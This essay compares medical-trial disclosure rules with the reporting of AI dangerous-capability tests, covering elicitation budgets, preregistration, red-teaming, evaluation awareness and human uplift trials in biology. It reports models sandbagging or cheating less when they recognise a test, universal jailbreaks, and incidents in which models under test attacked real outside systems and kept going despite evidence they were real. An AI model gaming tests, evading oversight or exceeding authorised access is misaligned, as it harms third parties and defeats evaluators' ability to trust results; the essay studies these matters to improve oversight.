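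Recent experiments show that this bias can be large, at least for hacking. Several vary the token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write during a task (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On a set of self-contained hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. On a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break through, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

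A developer that tested only at 2.5 million tokens could have reported the 2-hour figure in good faith. If its danger threshold were an 8-hour task, it would have ruled out a capability the model had.

Attackers could close this gap with a larger token budget. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59 percent and required no technical sophistication from the person running the model. Performance had not levelled off at 100 million tokens.

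Larger budgets do not help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published tests usually allow with much larger ones, giving each of six models several tries.

| Test | Usual budget (upper end), in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
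| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The small gains on the two software tests partly reflect budgets that were already large. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those tests by about 25 percent. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, yet extra tokens made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that computing time helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. That makes it risky to apply the hacking results to biological weapons, where a model often cannot check whether its advice would work.

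Test results also depend on the scaffold, which is the software around a model. A scaffold might make the model write a plan before starting, or have a second copy of the model check the work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. For one model, Claude Opus 4.7, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the harder tasks was 14 percentage points, or 28 without the runs that a software bug had ruined. Part of the gap may come from the tools, because one scaffold gave the model a web browser, while the other two gave it a search tool and a text editor. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The results contradicted this, so developers can't assume that the dependence will go away as models improve.

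*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy that treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A company that holds this view cannot treat a low score as proof that a capability is absent. It has to argue instead that attackers are unlikely to do much better than its testers did.

### Medicine explores too

Medical researchers also do exploratory work, and Part 11 exempts phase 1 drug trials and exploratory outcomes. So medicine and AI testing differ partly in how much of their work is exploratory rather than confirmatory.

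Copying these exemptions would still be a mistake. After a phase 1 trial, a company normally has to run larger trials, which it must register, before it can sell the drug. An exploratory test of an AI model, however, may be the last test before release.

The incentives also differ. A drug company that finds an unexpected benefit will usually want to publicise it, so a legal requirement to disclose the data would add little, but an AI developer that finds an unexpected danger may prefer not to disclose it. Suppose the developer with the practice network has promised extra safeguards if its model enters fifteen machines. In the planned test, the model enters thirteen. The next day an engineer tries a new technique and the model enters sixteen. With a medical-style exemption, the company could label the second result exploratory and publish only the first.

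Medicine's rules on side effects are a better precedent for such discoveries. A sponsor must report every serious adverse event, such as a case of liver failure, even if the protocol didn't anticipate it. An equivalent rule for AI would cover the sixteen machines. The rule of three also applies to drug trials. If 300 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be 1 percent, or 10,000 cases for every million patients.

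In an adaptive trial, researchers change the design as results come in, but they write the rules for those changes beforehand. They might start with three doses, drop the least effective one after 100 patients, and end the trial early if the benefit is already clear. Without such rules, repeated checking makes false positives more likely. If researchers look at the data at five evenly spaced points and use a 5 percent significance cut-off each time, a useless drug has about a 14 percent chance of appearing to work at least once. A cut-off of about 1.6 percent at each look brings the overall chance back to 5 percent.

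*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* proposes something similar for AI experiments. A researcher could register a rule to give the model more background text if it gets fewer than 20 percent of the pilot questions right, and to make the questions harder if it gets more than 90 percent right.

Adaptive designs narrow the difference between trials and capability tests but don't remove it. The team running an adaptive trial chooses among options it listed before the trial began. A capability tester may make changes that no such list would have included. For example, a tester who notices in the logs that the model keeps failing because it misreads a login page may write a tool to fix the problem.

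### What developers can fix in advance

Developers can still commit to some things before they know which techniques will work. They can name the threshold that would count as dangerous, the minimum elicitation effort they will make, and the conditions for stopping.

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) already provides a detailed procedure for preregistering an evaluation. It has six phases: goals, design, plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register their plan in a time-stamped repository at the end of the third phase, before collecting the main data. They can then run pilots and change the method if they document the changes, and they explain every departure from the plan in the final report. They can make the registered plan public or share it only with a review board or another trusted party.

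Carro and colleagues say that their protocol is poorly suited to purely exploratory work and very short timelines, and that human uplift trials may need a different protocol. They consider theirs most useful when people will rely on the results as evidence, as in an audit. People rely on a rule-out claim in this way even when much of the work behind it was exploratory. The testers can explore freely, then register a plan for the final measurements that the claim will rest on.

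For the practice network, such a plan might contain the following:

- The model counts as dangerous if it can enter fifteen of the twenty machines.
- Two engineers will spend at least four weeks on elicitation, using professional security tools and a version of the model without training to refuse.
- For any machine that the model has not entered by then, the testers will make at least 300 further attempts with the best set-up they have found. If all of them fail, the upper bound for that machine is 1 percent.
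- The testers will keep raising the token budget until the score levels off by a stated measure.
- Any genuine success counts towards the fifteen, whether or not it came from a planned method.

The last item matters most. A trial protocol limits which successes a sponsor can present as confirmed, whereas this plan limits when a developer can claim that a capability is absent. Testers remain free to try anything else, so the plan avoids the common objection that preregistration discourages the unplanned tinkering that leads to surprising discoveries.

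#### When to stop

The stopping condition is the hardest part to write. One possible measure comes from McFadyen and colleagues, who convert the gain from the final doubling of the token budget into a gain per tenfold increase. They describe the remaining growth as weak if that figure is under 1 percentage point. Suppose a model solves 38 percent of tasks with 25 million tokens and 41 percent with 50 million. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so the 3-point gain converts to about 10 points per tenfold increase, and the testers should continue.

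Under a strict version of this rule, testing might never stop. All ten models that AISI tested on its set of hacking tasks were still improving by this measure at 50 million tokens. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more computing time no longer helps a model reach harder tasks, but for hacking those budgets could be very large.

A developer in this position could still make a more limited claim. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate on its hacking tasks. If a doubling adds 3 points and the model is 30 points below the danger threshold, reaching the threshold would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much computing. An attempt that originally cost $10 would then cost about $10,000. The developer could say that the model is below the threshold for anyone who cannot spend that much. This claim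 depends on the trend continuing and on prices staying the same. Computing prices tend to fall, so the claim would need regular revision, but the public would learn more from it than from a bare statement that the model is below the threshold.

#### How much effort is enough

A score may also level off because the set-up is poor. Testers cannot show that they have tried the right methods just by making more attempts, so they have to support this part of a rule-out claim with argument.

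*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them before outside experts. For an existing model, these assumptions include that the testers have thought of all the relevant ways it could do harm, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail at the real tasks they represent, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

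Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the third assumption when the worry is misuse by people. Testers can give themselves advantages that ordinary users lack, such as a version of the model that does not refuse and the chance to train it further. If testers still fail, users with less access will probably fail too. When the worry is that a model might cause harm on its own initiative, testers have no human attacker to outdo and would need to get close to the true limit of the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone can currently justify claiming to have done that.

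They also want governments to halt AI development if a developer cannot justify its assumptions. Given their view of the evidence, this could stop a lot of work, and many people who favour disclosure would reject it. A legislature could still adopt the publication duty alone. The main risk then is that companies would publish the same vague paragraph with every model. Outside experts could object, but would need to know what the testers had tried.

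#### Whether companies would game the plan

A developer could also set a low minimum, or write its plan after it already knows the result. Writing the plan late is a particular worry in AI because developers often test early versions of a model during training and may have a good idea of the final score. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* calls for researchers to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried. Carro and colleagues suggest that reviewers who comment on a plan can ask for small changes, which makes it awkward to register a finished study. A developer could also reduce the problem by registering its plan before training ends, when the final model does not yet exist.

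To set the minimum effort, regulators could start from published practice. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives a checklist that includes a baseline for comparison, a pilot study, fixes for obvious failures, and a thorough attempt at prompting techniques. AISI's researchers also report negative results to each other, as well as positive ones. According to AISI, research suggests that good elicitation can improve performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold.

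Starace's scaffold experiment is a useful example of registration because the plan was public and the final study departed from it. The plan called for the models to use their extended reasoning modes, but Starace left these off because the cost was hard to predict. The study also completed only 5,907 of its 6,255 planned runs, mostly because of the software bug. Starace discloses both changes. Readers of a rule-out claim would want to know about the first because it reduced elicitation to save money.

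Registering a minimum set of dangerous-capability tests lets readers check whether a developer's report leaves any of them out. Otherwise, readers can examine the tests the developer reports but can't see the ones it decided not to run. There is also another reason to register tests. Some economists doubt that registration is worth the trouble when an AI experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, and the usual answer is that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a flattering result.

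Developers could build on the frameworks that SB 53 requires, which already cover thresholds and tests. But the act does not require them to state the number of attempts or the token budget behind a particular rule-out claim. Without the number of attempts, a reader cannot calculate even the 3/*n* bound.

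## Adversarial testing and models that can tell they are being tested

A clinical trial's results table follows its protocol. Critics of the comparison object that AI developers cannot report capability tests this way because the tests are adversarial. This can mean that testers act as attackers and keep changing their methods, that real attackers keep searching after release, or that the model may recognise a test and behave differently.

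### Testers who play the attacker

Red-teaming is testing in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse to help with weapons and added a filter that blocks dangerous answers. The red team makes a request, sees which safeguard stopped it, changes the request and tries again. Because each attempt depends on what happened in the previous ones, the team can't write the full protocol in advance.

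Dose-finding trials, a common type of phase 1 study, also proceed step by step. In one standard design, doctors give a low dose to three patients. If none has a severe reaction, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose. The doctors stop raising the dose once two patients at any one dose have had severe reactions. A few small groups are enough to find the limit because doses come in an order, and patients who can tolerate 100 milligrams can almost certainly tolerate 50. Attacks have no such order, so a model that resists an elaborate attack may still fail against a simple one that nobody tried.

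Red-team results are also hard to summarise as rates. AISI has tested 22 anonymised models with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. These produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about 3.4 percent of attempts. If 3.4 percent of the patients in a trial had headaches, a doctor could expect a similar rate in similar patients. The red-team figure doesn't predict how often future attacks will succeed, because an attacker who finds a method that works can keep using it. The finding that all 22 models were vulnerable is more informative.

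When every model fails, though, readers need another way to tell strong safeguards from weak ones. AISI's December 2025 trends report measured how long its red-teamers took to discover a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. That time rose from minutes to several hours, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*.

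Medicine already has a way to report the time to an event that has not yet happened. Cancer trials measure how long patients survive, and if a patient is still alive when a 30-month trial ends, the researchers record the survival time as at least 30 months. A developer could likewise report that its red team found no universal jailbreak in 400 hours. A fixed table can therefore work for adversarial testing if it includes the effort spent and describes the testers, since 400 hours without a jailbreak is much stronger evidence when the testers are the world's best red-teamers than when they are new recruits.

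### Attackers after release

Doctors and patients also use drugs in ways that trials did not cover. Doctors may prescribe a drug off-label, such as for a disease or age group outside its approval, and some patients skip doses or take too many. Trial patients are therefore not a random sample of later users either.

Doctors and patients want a drug to work, and hardly anyone looks for the most harmful way to take it. Attackers do look for the most harmful way to use a model, and they can share what they find. A dangerous reaction in one patient out of 10,000 doesn't change the next patient's risk, but if one attacker out of 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards and posts the method online, the other 9,999 can copy it. New methods also keep appearing. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Most red teams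 that finished their work in January would not have tried it.

The closest medical case is probably opioid painkillers. Some people crush slow-release tablets to get the whole dose at once, so manufacturers have developed tablets that are harder to crush or dissolve. The FDA advises these companies to have laboratory staff try to defeat these protections, which is effectively red-teaming. But the laboratory work has no human participants, so it isn't a clinical trial, and Part 11 doesn't require anyone to register it or publish the results. That exclusion supports the physician's advice that the AI industry should look elsewhere for guidance on deliberate misuse.

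### Models that recognise a test

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways a model's awareness that it is being tested could spoil a result. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the model might sandbag, or deliberately do worse than it can. In a test of how it tends to behave, it might act more honestly or cautiously than it would in ordinary use. Sandbagging threatens a rule-out claim more directly, but most published measurements concern behaviour.

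The simplest measurement is to count how often a model's written reasoning mentions being in a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at the testing organisation Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported rates of 1 to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for an experimental model.

A model may also recognise a test without writing that down, so other researchers look at its internal activity. They train a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell from this activity whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports probe scores (AUROC) above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models studied. Given one random prompt of each kind, a probe with that score rates the test prompt as more test-like over 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This shows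 that the information is present in the network, but not that the model uses it.

#### Whether awareness changes behaviour

To find that out, researchers have to vary the model's belief about whether it is being tested and measure how its behaviour changes. Hobbhahn described an experiment in which Apollo edited a model's chain of thought. Covert misbehaviour went up when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested and went down when they inserted it.

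*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a simpler experiment. The models did a task that offered a tempting way to cheat, and some of the prompts began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Adding the line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent, but the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task, so the exact figures are tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, which suggests that its very low cheating rates on most of peralice's obvious traps overstated its honesty.

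There is some evidence of this in capability tests too. METR planted false labels in some of the tasks it gave to GPT-5. The model refused more often when a task was labeled as a test of dangerous hacking abilities, and it rarely mentioned the label in its final answer, according to a passage Ivanov quotes from METR's report. Testers can see a refusal and discount it, but they would find it much harder to catch a model that attempted the task and deliberately did it badly.

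Knowing that it is being tested does not always make a model look safer. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* recounts a Google DeepMind finding that Gemini behaved *less* ethically in artificial scenarios it took for puzzles or hacking exercises. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* reports no real difference between models that believed they were being tested and models that believed they were deployed. It also describes a detector that wrongly flagged an OpenAI model as scheming because of an empty file, so some of the disagreement may come from faulty measurement.

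#### Why the share of aware runs is not enough

Suppose a model recognises that it is being tested in 400 of 1,000 runs, and does something dangerous in 100 of the 1,000. If awareness made no difference, the rate in ordinary use would be about 10 percent. If awareness stopped the behaviour completely, all 100 cases would have come from the other 600 runs, and the rate would be about 17 percent. If awareness caused the behaviour, all 100 would have come from the 400 aware runs, and the rate in ordinary use could be zero.

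If the model recognised the test in 900 runs, the rate in ordinary use could be anything from zero to 100 percent. A reader therefore needs to know how often the model recognised the test and how its behaviour differed when it did.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the model report for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of whether choices shaped by awareness of a test made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic does publish how often such choices appear to occur. Its automated judge scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

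#### The comparison with placebos

Patients also change when they are observed. Someone who believes they are taking a painkiller often feels less pain, and people tend to take their pills more reliably when a researcher is counting them. Researchers deal with this by giving one group a placebo and not telling patients which group they are in. Expectation and observation then affect both groups about equally, so the difference between the groups is still a fair estimate of the drug's effect.

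A capability test usually has no such second group. The developer wants to know how the model would act outside the test, and comparing two sets of test runs does not answer that. Medicine's method does work for the narrower question of whether a cue changes the result. The experiments by peralice and METR were in effect small two-arm trials of a label. But if the model already suspects a test without the label, adding it will change little, just as a drug will seem useless if the placebo group has been taking it too. So the small change in Fable 5.1 could mean that the model ignored the label or that it already suspected a test.

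#### What developers and outside testers conclude

Upstox reports that, according to Anthropic, suspecting a test had a "moderate effect" on Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour, generally making it more compliant with safety expectations. *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, from gentic.news, reports that Apollo, an outside tester, found nothing egregious in preliminary tests, but that the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR, another outside tester, answered "Uncertain" when rating the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals.

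In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judges it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that appears across many situations and has gone unnoticed. This judgment rests partly on tests of the models' behaviour. The limitations section lists four ways the assessment could be wrong: "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe", models may be better at acting covertly than Anthropic thinks, abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, and some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

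Anthropic argues that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines the company's tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, replies that this awareness undermines them far more if the model is dangerous. He seems right, because a safe model and a deceptive one would both behave well in a test they recognised, so good behaviour in such a test does little to distinguish them. Bad behaviour is more informative, as the incidents of 2026 showed.

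### Tests that reached real systems

To find out whether a model can hack, testers have to let it try, usually with its safety filters off. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, several of its models had gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests and found that three of its models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In September, after scanning about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

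AISI had a similar incident, except that its testers had allowed internet access on purpose, to match what a human attacker would have. In late July, models under test acted against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI's *Incident Report* and Anthropic's later account give enough detail to set the figures out like a trial's adverse-event table:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
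|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and the most serious attempts failed, but it said the margin had been narrow in several cases. The rates need careful interpretation because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some later runs used what an earlier run had left behind. This differs from a clinical trial, where one patient's liver failure does not usually make another patient's more likely.

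AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reviewed how it designs them. It had resumed most of its testing by October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

#### Why the cause should not decide what gets reported

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model mostly continued as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets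 it continue the task.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reached a similar view of the AISI incident. In simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 often attacked people even when, if asked directly, it said doing so would harm real people. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation.

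Improvement is harder to interpret when models may recognise that they are being tested. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognise the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

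Medicine's rule on adverse events suits this situation well because an event counts whatever its suspected cause, so a mistaken early theory cannot keep it out of the record. An equivalent rule for AI would cover any unauthorised action against an outside system, whether the testers blamed the model or the network settings. Unlike trial participants, the owners of the hacked systems had not agreed to take part, which if anything makes the case for reporting stronger.

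SB 53's loss-of-control provision would not have required these disclosures, because nobody died or was injured. The law's incident rule also doesn't cover a testing body like AISI.

An incident rule would also have to cover how testers look for incidents. Trial staff examine patients on a schedule, but Anthropic began its large review only after OpenAI's disclosure. Mowshowitz cites this timing as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved. A report of "no incidents" means little unless testers also disclose who searched which logs, and how.

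### What a reader would need to know

For the network of twenty practice machines, a developer could cover the main gaps in a few lines. The entries below are invented.

| Item | What the developer might report |
|---|---|
| Effort | Three professional security testers spent 900 hours and made 6,000 attempts. |
| Access | They used the final model with refusal training removed and filters off, but could not examine its internal activity. |
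| Signs of awareness | The model mentioned a possible test in 31 percent of runs. It entered thirteen machines without a label saying "test" and eleven with one. |
| Incidents | In one run, the model contacted a system outside the practice network. The developer told the owner and searched the logs of all 6,000 runs. |

Outside reviewers should also describe their access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) do this at the top of their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part but made no redactions. Readers can therefore see that METR checked Anthropic's argument without testing the models itself.

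Developers should also say which outside testers did not get access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to demand a model and relies on developers' goodwill. The US government asked American companies not to share unreleased models with AISI, then reversed that request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, according to the headline of Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. SB 53 requires a statement on outside involvement, but the statement need not say who asked to test the model and was refused.

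## Human uplift trials, the AI tests that are real trials

A human uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. In the strictest trials, researchers randomly assign people to the two groups, specify the outcome in advance and count the successes in each group. Late-stage drug trials have the same design, with a drug in place of access to a model, so these are the AI tests that medicine's disclosure rules are most likely to suit.

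### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest randomised trial of whether AI helps novices carry out complex biology tasks in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, most of them undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, had eight weeks in a working biology laboratory near Boston. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous questions.

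The tasks used low-risk materials to represent the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. After a warm-up with pipettes, participants had three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. A fifth task was to measure a quantity of RNA. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out the method and pick the right supplies from a list that included useless ones. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to groups. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

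Before participants started work, the team registered the trial on AsPredicted, a website that stores time-stamped research plans. It registered a fuller statistical plan after the trial began, but before the analysts learned who was in which group. The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI and five people without it completed them.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
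|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary) | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect, so none of these differences is statistically significant. Some results suggested that AI helped. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

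The registered plans make the reporting much easier to judge. Among other changes, the researchers cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They also replaced the planned significance test with one better suited to small numbers. Someone who knew the results by group could have used either change to create or remove a difference, but the team made both before it had that information.

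The plans also limit how anyone can present the cell culture result. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5 percent of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. An author could have led with that result to alarm readers, or a developer with the three core tasks to reassure them. But readers can see that the plan made the core tasks the primary outcome and the full group of 153 the main population.

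### How large an effect the trial could miss

Statistical power is the chance that a study will produce a significant result if a true effect of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90 percent power, expecting 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Far fewer people in both groups did, so the trial had much less power than planned.

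With the internet group's five successes held fixed, the AI group needed at least 13 successes, or 17 percent of its members, for a statistically significant difference. Under the test the researchers used, 12 successes would have given a P value of 0.064, and 13 would have given 0.041. If AI truly doubles a novice's chance of success, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, about 10 of the group's 77 members would be expected to succeed. The chance of 13 or more successes would be about 21 percent, so on these assumptions the trial would miss a true doubling about four times out of five.

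The internet group's total could also have been different, which slightly raises the chance of detecting an effect. Hong and colleagues put the power at about 36 percent for a doubling of the odds of success and 73 percent for a tripling. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the doubling in the example.

So the result only weakly supports a rule-out claim. If a developer had said in advance that doubling a novice's chance of success would be dangerous, this trial could not have shown that its model was safe, because the interval runs up to 2.62. A developer can also easily get a result of "no significant difference" by running a small trial or setting a task so hard that almost everyone fails. The upper end of the interval would reveal either tactic, so a reporting rule should require it.

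*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for these trials. One is to use a significance level of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims that AI caused an effect. This stricter level suits a company's claim that its product makes workers faster, but in a test for danger it would make a reassuring result easier to obtain. Detecting a doubling at that level would take roughly 600 people per group. The guidelines also call for effect sizes with confidence intervals, which are a better basis for ruling out a danger than the significance test.

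### How people read the null result

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result" for the core tasks. It still concludes from the result, with some confidence, that AI did not help a great deal.

Before the trial, biologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, reports in a post for METR (2026) that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the outcome. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together once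 respondents had seen the result and each other's forecasts. The same forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with a smaller rise in risk, a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people.

The trial offers only limited reassurance. Participants may have used the models badly. In the AI group, 40 percent never uploaded an image, although showing a model a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious way to get help. But people who used AI more did not do detectably better at cell culture, so it isn't clear how much extra practice would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

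Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Someone with laboratory training is already much closer to being able to make a weapon, and a model that cannot teach a beginner to keep cells alive might still solve a specialist's last problem. Righetti agrees that the trial directly tested only one kind of threat, and expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run.

The type of task also matters a great deal. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two studies are compatible if models are better at supplying knowledge than at teaching hands-on skills. But a developer that ran both could publish only the one that suited it, which is the problem that registration addresses.

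### Developers' own uplift studies

AI companies also run uplift studies, mostly on written tasks. In January 2024 OpenAI published a study of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that the correction was too strict. Such corrections reduce false alarms but make true effects easier to miss, which matters for any test of danger.

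Anthropic's later studies found larger differences. In its report on Claude Opus 4.5, people with doctoral-level training scored 1.97 times as high on a virology task with the model as with the internet alone. Its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a study in which 33 biologists planned a catastrophic biological scenario. They averaged 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, a significant difference, although none of the plans was fully workable. These results are compatible with those of the laboratory trial, since a good plan on paper may still fail in the laboratory. They also show that a small study can detect an effect when it scores everyone on a scale instead of counting a handful of successes.

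Readers of model reports often cannot tell how a developer ran its uplift study. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such studies. One complained that model cards do not make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or worked on an intensive planning exercise. Without these details, a score such as 0.64 is hard to interpret.

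The interviews covered 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. Researchers had published nine, and four were under review. They did not expect to publish the other three, because of commercial or security concerns. Outsiders don't know what those three studies found, so this doesn't prove selective reporting. The sample is also limited evidence about industry, because only one interviewee worked for an AI company.

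### Existing law and guidance

Part 11 almost certainly does not cover the trial with 153 novices, because it applies to trials of drugs and medical devices, and a general-purpose chatbot that helps someone assemble DNA is neither. The trial also measured success at a laboratory task rather than a health outcome. The device rules could well cover a company that sold an AI system to diagnose cancer and compared patients' health with and without it. The requirement to report results may therefore apply to trials of medical AI products but not to trials that test whether an AI system could help someone kill people.

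SB 53 would not have required publication either, because it applies to developers and Active Site is an independent nonprofit. A large developer that ran the same trial under its own safety framework would have to publish a summary when it released the model, but the summary could leave out the confidence interval.

Hong and colleagues therefore registered and published by choice. They followed CONSORT, a checklist for reporting medical trials, and accounted for every participant, described the participants in each group, and reported every main outcome. An advisory board weighed the risks of publishing and authorised it. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up. There is no sign that this affected the paper. But Part 11 requires sponsors to disclose agreements that restrict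 an outside investigator from publishing, and a similar rule would be useful here because AI companies fund much of this research and supply the models.

Three of medicine's rules apply to uplift trials almost unchanged: researchers must register the trial before the first participant starts, name the primary outcome, and report the result whatever it is. The paper came out six months after the last session, which would also have met Part 11's one-year deadline.

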